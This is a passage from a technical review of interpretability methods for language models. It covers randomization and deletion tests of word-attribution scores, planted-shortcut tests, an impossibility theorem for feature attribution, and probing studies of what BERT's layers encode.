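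The input affects the scores less for text than for images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests on a BERT classifier of film reviews. When integrated gradients adds up the scores within a word's embedding, positive and negative values tend to cancel. After randomization, the typical similarity between old and new word scores was close to zero. The scores also looked different when the model was trained on shuffled labels. The averages come from only ten texts, which is a very small sample.

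A larger study, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), had less reassuring results. The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four classification tasks. They randomized only the classification layers at the top of each model, then compared the highest-scoring quarter of the words before and after. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For comparison, they measured the same overlap between two trained models that differed only in the random starting weights of their classification layers and gave mostly the same predictions.

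| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and randomized models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two sets of words picked at random would overlap by about 14 percent. With plain gradients, randomizing the classification layers changed the top words no more than retraining them did. Only SHAP showed a large difference between randomizing and retraining.

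The two text studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared signed scores, while Zafar and colleagues used the length of each word's vector of scores, which has no sign. Earlier tests on images had found that signs can change completely while sizes stay similar.

The low overlap between trained models is a separate problem, because a company that retrains its classifier could find that the reasons it gives customers change while nearly all its decisions stay the same. This doesn't violate the axiom of implementation invariance, which covers only networks that give identical outputs for every possible input.

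Several researchers have objected to the randomization tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. One of the original datasets contains handwritten digits on an empty background. Highlighting the digit might be correct for both a trained network and a random one, so similar maps are weak evidence against a saliency method.

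Yona and Greenfeld therefore trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. This time, Guided BackProp's maps for the trained network and a random one clearly differed. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels determined by only one photograph in each pair. Guided BackProp highlighted that photograph for the trained network but both photographs for untrained networks. They show only a few examples, but a method that ignored the network could not have produced these differences.

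Another objection is that the tests reward noise. A method that produced new random scores each time would pass easily, because no two of its maps would look alike. Binder, Weber and colleagues show this mathematically in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They argue that it helps explain why plain gradients, whose maps are noisy, do so well.

They also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score in both cases. This objection applies strongly to the study by Zafar and colleagues, who left most of each model unchanged. Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of pictures with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Guided BackProp did better than plain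 gradients and integrated gradients on this measure, the opposite of its ranking in the randomization test.

Randomization can still expose a method whose scores stay the same on many tasks even when the model changes. It isn't a good way to rank methods whose scores do change.

### Deleting words

If a word has a high score, removing it should change the output. Zafar and colleagues removed words in order of score, starting with the highest, and recorded what percentage they had removed when the predicted label changed. For BERT on short film reviews, they had to remove 61 percent of the words when the scores were random, 50 percent when the scores came from plain gradients, 38 percent with integrated gradients and 22 percent with SHAP.

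All three methods therefore found words that mattered, but the comparison favours SHAP because SHAP computes its scores by removing words, which is also how the test works. Like LIME, the test has the problem of running the model on unnatural text. It can also miss words the model used. If a review praises a film in five different ways, removing one of them may not change the prediction.

The methods also beat random scores on models with randomized classification layers, which Zafar and colleagues counted as a failure. That seems too harsh, because a random classifier still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. But the result does mean a good deletion score is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

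Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the words scored least important for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They scored each word by the dot product of its gradient and embedding. The remaining words should have been the ones that mattered.

One of their models, built before BERT, answered questions about a passage of text. It correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the procedure cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

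On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100 on a measure of correct answers, compared with 81 for people who saw the full ones, even though the shortening was designed to keep the model's answers the same. The results were similar for questions about pictures. When people chose between a shortened text and one with words removed at random, they showed little preference.

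Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be less certain about nonsense. For example, one passage gave the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The word "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. Nobody could have answered the question without it, but the model's confidence hardly changed. The low score therefore correctly reflected how little the word affected the model's confidence, and the fault lay with the model.

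A model's confidence is therefore an unreliable measure in deletion tests. By some metrics, "did" would count as an excellent explanation because it is enough to produce the answer, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about how the model found that answer in the passage.

The scores were also unstable. In another question, removing one supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened texts. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words.

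More recent tests use soft deletion, which randomly replaces word embeddings with zeros, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. For example, a word with a score of 0.8 stays 80 percent of the time. One measure, Soft-NS, is high if the model's output stays close to the original when high-scoring words tend to stay. Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in Soft-NS, since a method can raise it by giving every word a fairly high score, which keeps more of the text and so changes the output less.

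They demonstrated this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and long film reviews:

| Scores | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores beat every established method in this comparison. Only Huang and Chan's new method did slightly better than random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

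Their correction makes all methods keep the same share of the text. It raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The ranking of the words stays the same. The full test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

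After the correction, random scores had the worst average on Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral. The companion measure, which tends to remove high-scoring words and rewards a large change in output, gave less clear results. On Mistral, random scores averaged 0.499, the same as integrated gradients and slightly more than plain gradients, at 0.490. This is weak support for both the scores and the test, and it is hard to tell which is at fault.

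### Planting the answer

Some classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want an explanation to reveal this kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues designed the special-token test described earlier with this use in mind.

The experiment used three kinds of shortcut, planted in the training data. In the simplest, a single token decided the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label. Models trained on these data correctly labelled at least 99.7 percent of the test texts containing shortcuts, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent, so the successful models must have used the tokens.

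The table shows how well each method found the tokens for BERT on short film reviews. For the two-token shortcuts, it gives the average share of the two tokens that were among the two top-scoring words.

| Method | Single token | Token with a companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (mask token as reference) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
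| LIME (3,000 samples) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

LIME was nearly perfect on single tokens in all three datasets, but on two-token shortcuts its results ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. This fits its design, which leaves out interactions between words. With only 100 samples, its result for single tokens in Wikipedia comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

A method that finds a simple shortcut may miss a slightly harder one. On an older recurrent network, gradient times input found every shortcut that consisted of a single token, but it scored just 0.35 on long reviews when the shortcut also required a second token.

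Planting answers is the most direct test of faithfulness described here, because the researcher knows what the model relies on and doesn't have to guess from its confidence. But the planted tokens were easy to find because they appeared nowhere in the original texts and completely decided the label, whereas a real model may combine dozens of weak clues. Gradient length can find a planted token in BERT and still rank ordinary words badly. The test also doesn't cover shortcuts that depend on grammar or on the overlap between two sentences, which would be hard to recognise from highlighted words.

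The test also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the shortcut. Studies cited by Zafar and colleagues show that people can build models that give misleading explanations, so a reassuring explanation does not prove that a model is sound.

Ding and Koehn tested word scores for language models by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They assumed that if the two models behave alike, their word scores should be alike too. For a 16-layer transformer and its 4-layer imitation, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57 to 0.69 with SmoothGrad, but only 0.10 to 0.29 with plain gradients. For the QRNN, SmoothGrad's correlations were all below 0.15, although the imitation had just one layer fewer.

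The assumption is open to doubt because a small model can learn to give the same answers as another model for different reasons, and a faithful method would then give the two models different scores. Low correlations between their scores suggest that results from one model may not carry over to another, but they don't prove that the scores are wrong.

### Agreement with human reasons

Many studies measure plausibility instead, by comparing word scores with the words that people consider important, as the tests of LIME-LLM and DeBERTaV3 did.

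The grammar test by Ding and Koehn, described earlier, adapts the idea to language models. For example, if a model continues "the consultant that loves the parents" with a singular verb, "consultant" should score higher than "parents". The choice of verb also depends on meaning, which would make the result less clear, so Ding and Koehn replaced the model's final layer with a small one trained to predict only whether the verb is singular or plural.

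A method can do well on the grammar test and badly on other tests. In sentences with one male and one female character, SmoothGrad passed 98 percent of the time for an LSTM whose final layer predicted the gender of the next pronoun. But the correlation between SmoothGrad's scores for the LSTM and its scores for the LSTM's smaller imitation was only about 0.1.

Sometimes an implausible explanation doesn't show whether the method or the model went wrong. One sentence began with "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, which should agree with "fact". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which is also singular but is not the subject. Perhaps the methods were wrong, or perhaps the model got the right answer by relying on the wrong noun, in which case the explanation was faithful even though it was implausible.

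### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to judge explanations might be to test whether they help people predict a model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models classified film reviews, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

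In one version of the test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new ones. They then saw the original 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their guesses. In the other version, they saw a prediction and guessed how it would change if someone altered the input. The model was right on half the test examples and wrong on the other half, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct label.

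| Data | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | ±9.6 points |
| Personal details | 70.7% | +11.3 points | ±8.8 points |

LIME clearly helped with the table, but neither it nor the other four methods clearly helped with text. The margin of error is wide enough that LIME could still be useful for text. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the improvement on the table could have come from practice.

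The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. For example, they gave some of the best ratings to a combination of several methods that did not clearly improve their guesses.

This kind of test measures how useful an explanation is, which can differ from how faithful it is. A person may find a faithful explanation too complicated to use, or make the right guess by luck from an unfaithful one.

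Testing people is also expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed four language models examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations such as LIME scores, and asked them to predict its output on new texts. The explanations slightly improved the predictions of three models but worsened those of the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

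The explanations may have contributed little. Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, the language models matched the classifier's labels more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. Always choosing the correct label would have matched only 50 percent of the time, because the classifier was again wrong on half the texts. The language models were apparently solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations helped most when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

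Replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1" created a new problem, because the best results then came from explanations that only revealed which label each code stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, since these show most clearly whether an explanation conveys anything about that particular model.

### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far cover particular methods on particular models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on using scores from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP to judge what would happen if an input changed, a common use of these scores.

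The limit follows partly from completeness, the rule that the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the output for the reference input. A model with one input number is enough to show the problem. Suppose the reference value is 0, the actual value is 2, and three models give the following outputs, with straight lines in between:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
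|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

When the input is a single number, completeness fixes its score at 1 in all three cases. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradients at 2 are 0, 0.5 and −1, which distinguish the models.

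The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It makes two assumptions about the method:

- It is complete.
- If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input number, each number gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity, though it differs slightly from the axiom of that name described earlier.

It also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and that some reference values lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models always includes one that behaves in any chosen way near the input and follows almost any pattern of straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition.

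Suppose a user wants to know from the score whether a model has some local behaviour, such as a rising output. Let $D$ be the lowest rate at which the user detects this behaviour among all the models that have it, and $F$ the highest rate of false alarms among models with a given alternative behaviour, such as a falling output. The theorem states that

$$D \leq F$$

for every possible way of interpreting the score. Tossing a coin gives $D = F = 0.5$, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing. The proof works like the table above. For any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both, because its outputs further away can make up the difference.

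The theorem describes the worst case, which training might rarely produce, so the scores may still be informative for some trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore used five tabular and three image datasets to test how well the scores predicted whether increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images.

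None of these experiments used text, and the theorem applies to text only in part. It covers integrated gradients if the question is how changing the numbers in an embedding affects the model's output. But SHAP usually treats a word as either present or absent, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to inputs with more than a few possible values.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The proof, checked in the language Lean, relies on the existence of equally good models that use the inputs differently. Words in a text often carry overlapping information, so this may be one reason why the top words changed when Zafar and colleagues retrained a classifier.

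A user can escape the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by asking a narrower question. For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient gives the right answer. For larger ones, the user can make the changes and run the model. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. To find out whether changing one input number by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the user tries $n$ random values in that range. This gives no false alarms, and the detection rate is at least

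$$D = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs are enough for a detection rate of 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several inputs change together. With ten inputs, a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Questions about text can take much less work to answer. The housing office in the earlier example could check whether its classifier relies on "Sent from my phone" by deleting that line from a few hundred letters and counting how many labels change. This would answer the question directly, without word scores, though it would not explain everything the classifier does.

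## Probing classifiers and the layers of BERT

Probes, the other main approach of the period, test what information a model's internal vectors hold and which layers make it easiest to extract.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants to know whether the sixth layer of BERT holds information about parts of speech would take these steps:

1. Freeze BERT.
2. Run sentences through it in which linguists have already labeled every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
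3. Store the vector that layer 6 computes for each word, together with the word's label.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector alone.
5. Count how often the probe is right on sentences that it did not see in training.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 for every layer shows how the scores vary across the model. Freezing BERT's weights is essential because the researcher wants to know what BERT learned about parts of speech in pre-training. If the weights could change, training would adapt BERT's vectors to the task, and a high score would show what BERT can learn instead.

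The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per label, just as BERT's own classification layer does. With 17 parts of speech and vectors of 768 numbers, it has about 13,000 weights, far fewer than BERT itself. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, which can extract information that a linear probe would miss. If BERT has split a word into pieces, researchers usually take the vector of the first or last piece.

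Belinkov calls the model $f$, its representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$ $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$. The probe maps the representation to a predicted property $\hat{z}$:

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

He writes the probe's score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data used to train the model and $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the labeled data used for the probe. The score depends on the probe and its labeled data as well as the model, so layer 6 vectors that score 97 percent could score differently with another probe or other labeled sentences.

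### From word embeddings to sentence tests

Belinkov suggests that the first probing studies may have been those of Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by whether they improved a larger system, which revealed little about what the embeddings contained. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system to find out how much grammar it had learned, since, unlike older translation systems, it had none built in.

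Between 2016 and 2018, several groups developed tests for sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. Adi and colleagues tried to predict a sentence's length and word order from its vector. By 2018, Conneau and colleagues had a set of these tests for properties such as a sentence's tense and the depth of its grammatical tree.

Some researchers concluded from high probe scores that the representations were good, others that the information was readable or easy to extract, and a few that the model relied on it. Belinkov notes that they often used these terms without defining them. High scores may also partly reflect what the probe itself learned, so later studies report selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy on the task with its accuracy on random labels.

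### Edge probing

Before neural networks became dominant, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labeled the parts of speech, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order, although nobody designed them to.

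They used eight tasks. Most of the examples below come from the invented sentence "Maria bought the car because she needed it".

| Task | What the probe receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "bought" | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | "the car" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "car" and "bought" | object of the verb |
| Entities | "Maria" | person |
| Semantic roles | "Maria" and "bought" | the one who acts |
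| Coreference | "Maria" and "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "Maria" and "bought" | acted deliberately, was aware of it |
| Relations | "engine" and "car" in "the car's engine" | part and whole |

This format, known as edge probing, turns very different tasks into the same kind of problem. The probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and labels the span or the relation between the two. It has no access to the rest of the sentence. In the coreference example, it receives the vectors for "Maria" and "she" but none for "bought the car because", so any information it uses about the context must already be in the vectors for those two words.

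Tenney and colleagues measured the role of each layer in two ways. In the first, the probe received a weighted average of the vectors from all the layers. For word piece $i$, this is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the piece's vector at layer $\ell$, where layer 0 is the embeddings. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result. Training sets the weights and $\gamma$ along with the rest of the probe, so a large weight suggests that the layer was useful to the probe.

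The center of gravity sums up the weights in one number:

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

If layers 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the center of gravity is $0 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.3$. Weights of 0.35, 0 and 0.65 also give 1.3, even though the probe then doesn't use layer 1. If a probe gave equal weight to the embeddings and all 24 layers of BERT-large, the center of gravity would be 12, which could be mistaken for a preference for the middle layers.

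The second measure is cumulative scoring. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, a third on everything up to layer 2, and so on to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement over the previous probe:

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}_\ell - \text{Score}_{\ell-1}$$

They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain:

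$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, if the scores are 70 with the embeddings, 85 with layer 1 added and 90 with layer 2 added, the gains are 15 and 5. The result is $(1 \times 15 + 2 \times 5)/20 = 1.25$. This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets a typical example right, excluding examples it could already solve from the embeddings. The gains come from separate test data, whereas the weights come from the training data.

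### The order of the layers

On both measures, parts of speech came first in BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base had the same general order, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth as in the larger model.

The other three tasks fit the pipeline less well. The probe recognised many entities as soon as it could use layer 1, but kept improving slowly in much higher layers. For proto-roles and relations, the weights were nearly equal across layers, and the gains came from almost the whole network. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT concentrates information about syntax in a few layers but spreads information about meaning widely.

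The two measures gave the same order of tasks but pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough to guess many labels in the early layers, and that only the harder cases need the higher layers. In BERT-base, for instance, 89 percent of part-of-speech labels were correct at layer 0, before any layer had mixed in context.

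This makes it hard to assign part-of-speech tagging to a particular layer of BERT. The layer at which most answers become available differs from the layer most useful to a probe, and BERT itself may use the information in another layer. Later experiments tested the order again by changing the vectors directly.

Individual sentences can also depart from the order. One test sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat easily" and "toronto" is a baseball team. With access only to the lower layers of BERT-base, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a place. When higher layers are included, the semantic role probe identifies "toronto" as the one who was smoked, and the entity probe then changes its label to an organization. Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first treat "today" as a date, but with higher layers they treat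 "china today" as the name of a broadcaster.

Tenney and colleagues took these examples as a sign that BERT can use high-level information to revise low-level decisions. That may be right, but the labels come from separately trained probes. If one probe's answer changes a few layers after another's, the first change did not necessarily cause the second. The researchers also searched for ambiguous sentences, so the examples don't show how often such revisions happen.

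### Peaks in the middle layers

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues found that parts of speech were easiest to read from BERT's middle layers. They tested several models on seventeen tasks, using a linear probe on one layer at a time. The table gives some of the BERT-base results, scored out of 100.

| Task | Embeddings | Best layer | Top layer (12) |
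|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.0 | 97.0 (layer 6) | 96.1 |
| Short phrases ("chunks") | 69.9 | 92.6 (layer 7) | 89.4 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 83.5 | 95.9 (layer 8) | 94.8 |
| Type of semantic dependency | 80.4 | 93.2 (layer 8) | 90.1 |
| Named entities | 53.5 | 82.7 (layer 9) | 80.6 |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 76.9 (layer 11) | 76.8 |

In BERT-large, the score for parts of speech peaked at 96.7 in layers 13 and 14 and fell to 92.6 at layer 24.

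Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the claim that BERT handles parts of speech early comes from the choice of measure. In BERT-base, the part-of-speech score rises from 90.0 to 95.8 by layer 2, which is 83 percent of the total improvement. Parts of speech therefore appear near the bottom of the network when judged by gains, but in the middle when judged by the best layer.

The best layers in the table roughly follow the order of the pipeline, from layer 6 for parts of speech to layer 11 for coreference, but neighbouring layers often differ by only a few hundredths of a point, which is too small to support much of a conclusion. Coreference improves by just two points over the embeddings, so its late peak is poor evidence that BERT resolves pronouns such as "she" in layer 11.

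Liu and colleagues also found that a weighted mix of all the layers beat the best single layer on most tasks, so the information a probe needs is apparently spread across layers.

They suggest that probing scores fall in the last layers because those layers specialise in the pre-training task. They were able to test this on ELMo, an older family of models whose training code was available. The ELMo layers that were better at predicting neighbouring words did worse on the probing tasks.

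Liu and colleagues also used ELMo to find out why some probes failed. A low score can mean that the information is missing from the vectors or that the probe is too simple to extract it. They compared the linear probe with two larger probes, similar in size to each other: a network that processed each word's vector separately and a recurrent network that could combine the vectors of several words.

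| Task | Linear probe | Larger probe, one word at a time | Recurrent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding grammatical errors | 29.4 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Label three levels up the grammatical tree | 67.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 |

For grammatical errors, the two larger probes did about equally well, so the single-word vectors probably held the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't extract. For the tree labels, the recurrent probe did clearly better. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vector for each word did not contain all the necessary information, so the probe had to gather some of it from other words.

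### Other languages and other labels

Most of this work used English. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated it in Dutch with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They found that the tasks followed roughly the same order across the layers of both models. The layer weights peaked earlier in multilingual BERT, perhaps because a model that covers so many languages has to start turning its representations back into specific words sooner.

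They then examined parts of speech, using a separate probe for the embeddings and each of the 12 layers of both models. About 85 percent of the test words were tagged correctly by all 26 probes. On the remaining 1,720 words, the pattern across layers differed by part of speech, which a single overall peak does not show. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose for about six layers and then stayed level. The probes recognised nouns early, while their scores for verbs kept improving over more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers, where the probes also confused nouns with adjectives more often.

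BERT therefore does part-of-speech tagging across several layers, and different layers are better for different words. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining layers instead of choosing the one with the best overall score.

The results also depend on how linguists labeled the data. In "Maria bought the car", for example, PropBank gives Maria a numbered role, VerbNet uses a general role such as "Agent", and FrameNet uses one specific to the situation, such as "Buyer". Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed multilingual BERT with all three systems on the same sentences. Their English data had 5 PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles.

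The probes learned separate layer weights for the verb and for the word whose role they had to label. For the word with the role, they mostly used the same layers as a probe for grammatical dependencies, whichever system supplied the labels. For the verb, the English PropBank probe again used the layers associated with syntax, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which hold information about individual words. This makes sense because both systems group verbs by meaning before assigning roles.

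The German PropBank probe, whose labels researchers had converted from FrameNet annotations, behaved more like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes than like the English PropBank probe. So Tenney and colleagues' finding that semantic roles come after syntax in BERT's layers partly reflected their use of PropBank, the system most closely tied to syntax.

Another difficulty for the pipeline is that its stages may share the same information. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) tested this on RoBERTa and a multilingual version of it in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. They averaged the vectors of all the words that a probe had assigned to one category, such as auxiliary verbs (like "has" in "has done"). They then subtracted this average from the vectors of other words and ran the probe again.

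If the model stored each category separately, removing the average for auxiliaries should affect only auxiliaries. In RoBERTa, removing it also cut the probe's accuracy on ordinary verbs by 53 percent. Removing the average for ordinary verbs lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11 percent, and subtracting random vectors had little effect on any category. Starace and colleagues also found overlap between parts of speech and related grammatical dependencies, which a strict pipeline would treat as separate stages.

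### What the BERTology survey concluded

By 2020, Rogers and colleagues had enough studies to compare what different methods suggested about BERT's knowledge. Their conclusions were mixed in all three main areas.

Researchers concluded that BERT's representations have something like a tree structure in addition to word order. Probes could identify parts of speech and phrases, and one method could reconstruct parse trees from the geometry of the word vectors. BERT's predictions for a missing verb also depended on the subject, even in meaningless sentences or when another clause separated the subject from the verb. In other tests, however, its predictions stayed the same when researchers shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects, and it handled negation badly.

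Rogers and colleagues saw two possible explanations. BERT might encode syntax incompletely, or it might not need syntax for the tasks in question. They thought the second was more likely, because extra training on grammatical structure made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks.

Fewer studies examined meaning. Probes could detect types of entities, relations and semantic roles, and the vectors for an ambiguous word formed clusters that matched its senses. When filling gaps, BERT assigned "to tip a chef" a lower probability than "to tip a waiter" but a higher one than "to tip a robin", which suggests that it encoded some information about who plays which role. But it represented numbers poorly, and replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85 percent of its predictions. Although probes for named entities scored well, this sensitivity to particular names suggests that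 BERT lacked a general concept of a named person.

To test the world knowledge of BERT, a small model from 2018, researchers had it fill gaps in sentences such as "Cats like to chase [MASK]". For some types of facts, it did about as well as methods that draw on a database of facts. It was much worse at combining facts. It could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Some of its correct answers came from stereotypes, as when it predicted that someone with an Italian-sounding name was Italian.

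Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that information about syntax was most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Information about word order was strongest in the lower layers and began to fade around layer 4 of BERT-base. Rogers and colleagues were more doubtful about the popular idea that information about meaning is concentrated in the top layers. One study had claimed this, but only one of its semantic tasks scored best in the last layer. Scores on three others peaked around the middle layers and then fell considerably.

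### Attention heads

Other researchers looked for linguistic knowledge in BERT's attention weights. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for mixing information between positions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that some of the 144 heads pick out the direct object of a verb, the determiner of a noun or the object of a preposition with more than 75 percent accuracy. But a large share of the attention goes to the separator marker, which may act as a default target when a head has nothing relevant to attend to. According to Rogers and colleagues, no single head contains a complete grammatical tree, and one study found that fewer than half of the heads in fine-tuned models had patterns that could be linguistic. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. The weights show how much each position contributes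 to the next vector within one head, but BERT then combines the heads and transforms the result many more times. Published pictures of attention often show hand-picked examples, and Rogers and colleagues warn against treating them as definitive evidence.

### Newer generative models

Recent work on generative models supports some of the findings on BERT. Grammatical information is still easy to extract from a wide range of layers, and information about meaning is clearest in the middle of the network. The work gives much less support to the idea that the layers form a sequence of separate stages.

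*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers. Of the studies that used probes, 56 reported which layers gave the best results for syntax, most often the middle ones. These studies usually described syntactic information as stronger in those layers, without claiming that other layers lacked it. Graichen and colleagues therefore favour gradual, overlapping changes from layer to layer over a strict pipeline.

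BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results in the review, so the review is less informative about newer models than its date suggests. Of 147 probing studies, 85 percent succeeded in extracting syntactic information. Publication bias may explain some of this success rate, because researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used probes to compare 25 models, from BERT to newer generative models of up to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They used one probe to predict a word's inflection, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped", and another to predict its base form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked".

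In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer of both BERT and the generative models. Accuracy for the base form started at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models. The large generative models retained more of the information. In Turkish, where a word can take many forms, accuracy dropped from 95 to 25 percent.

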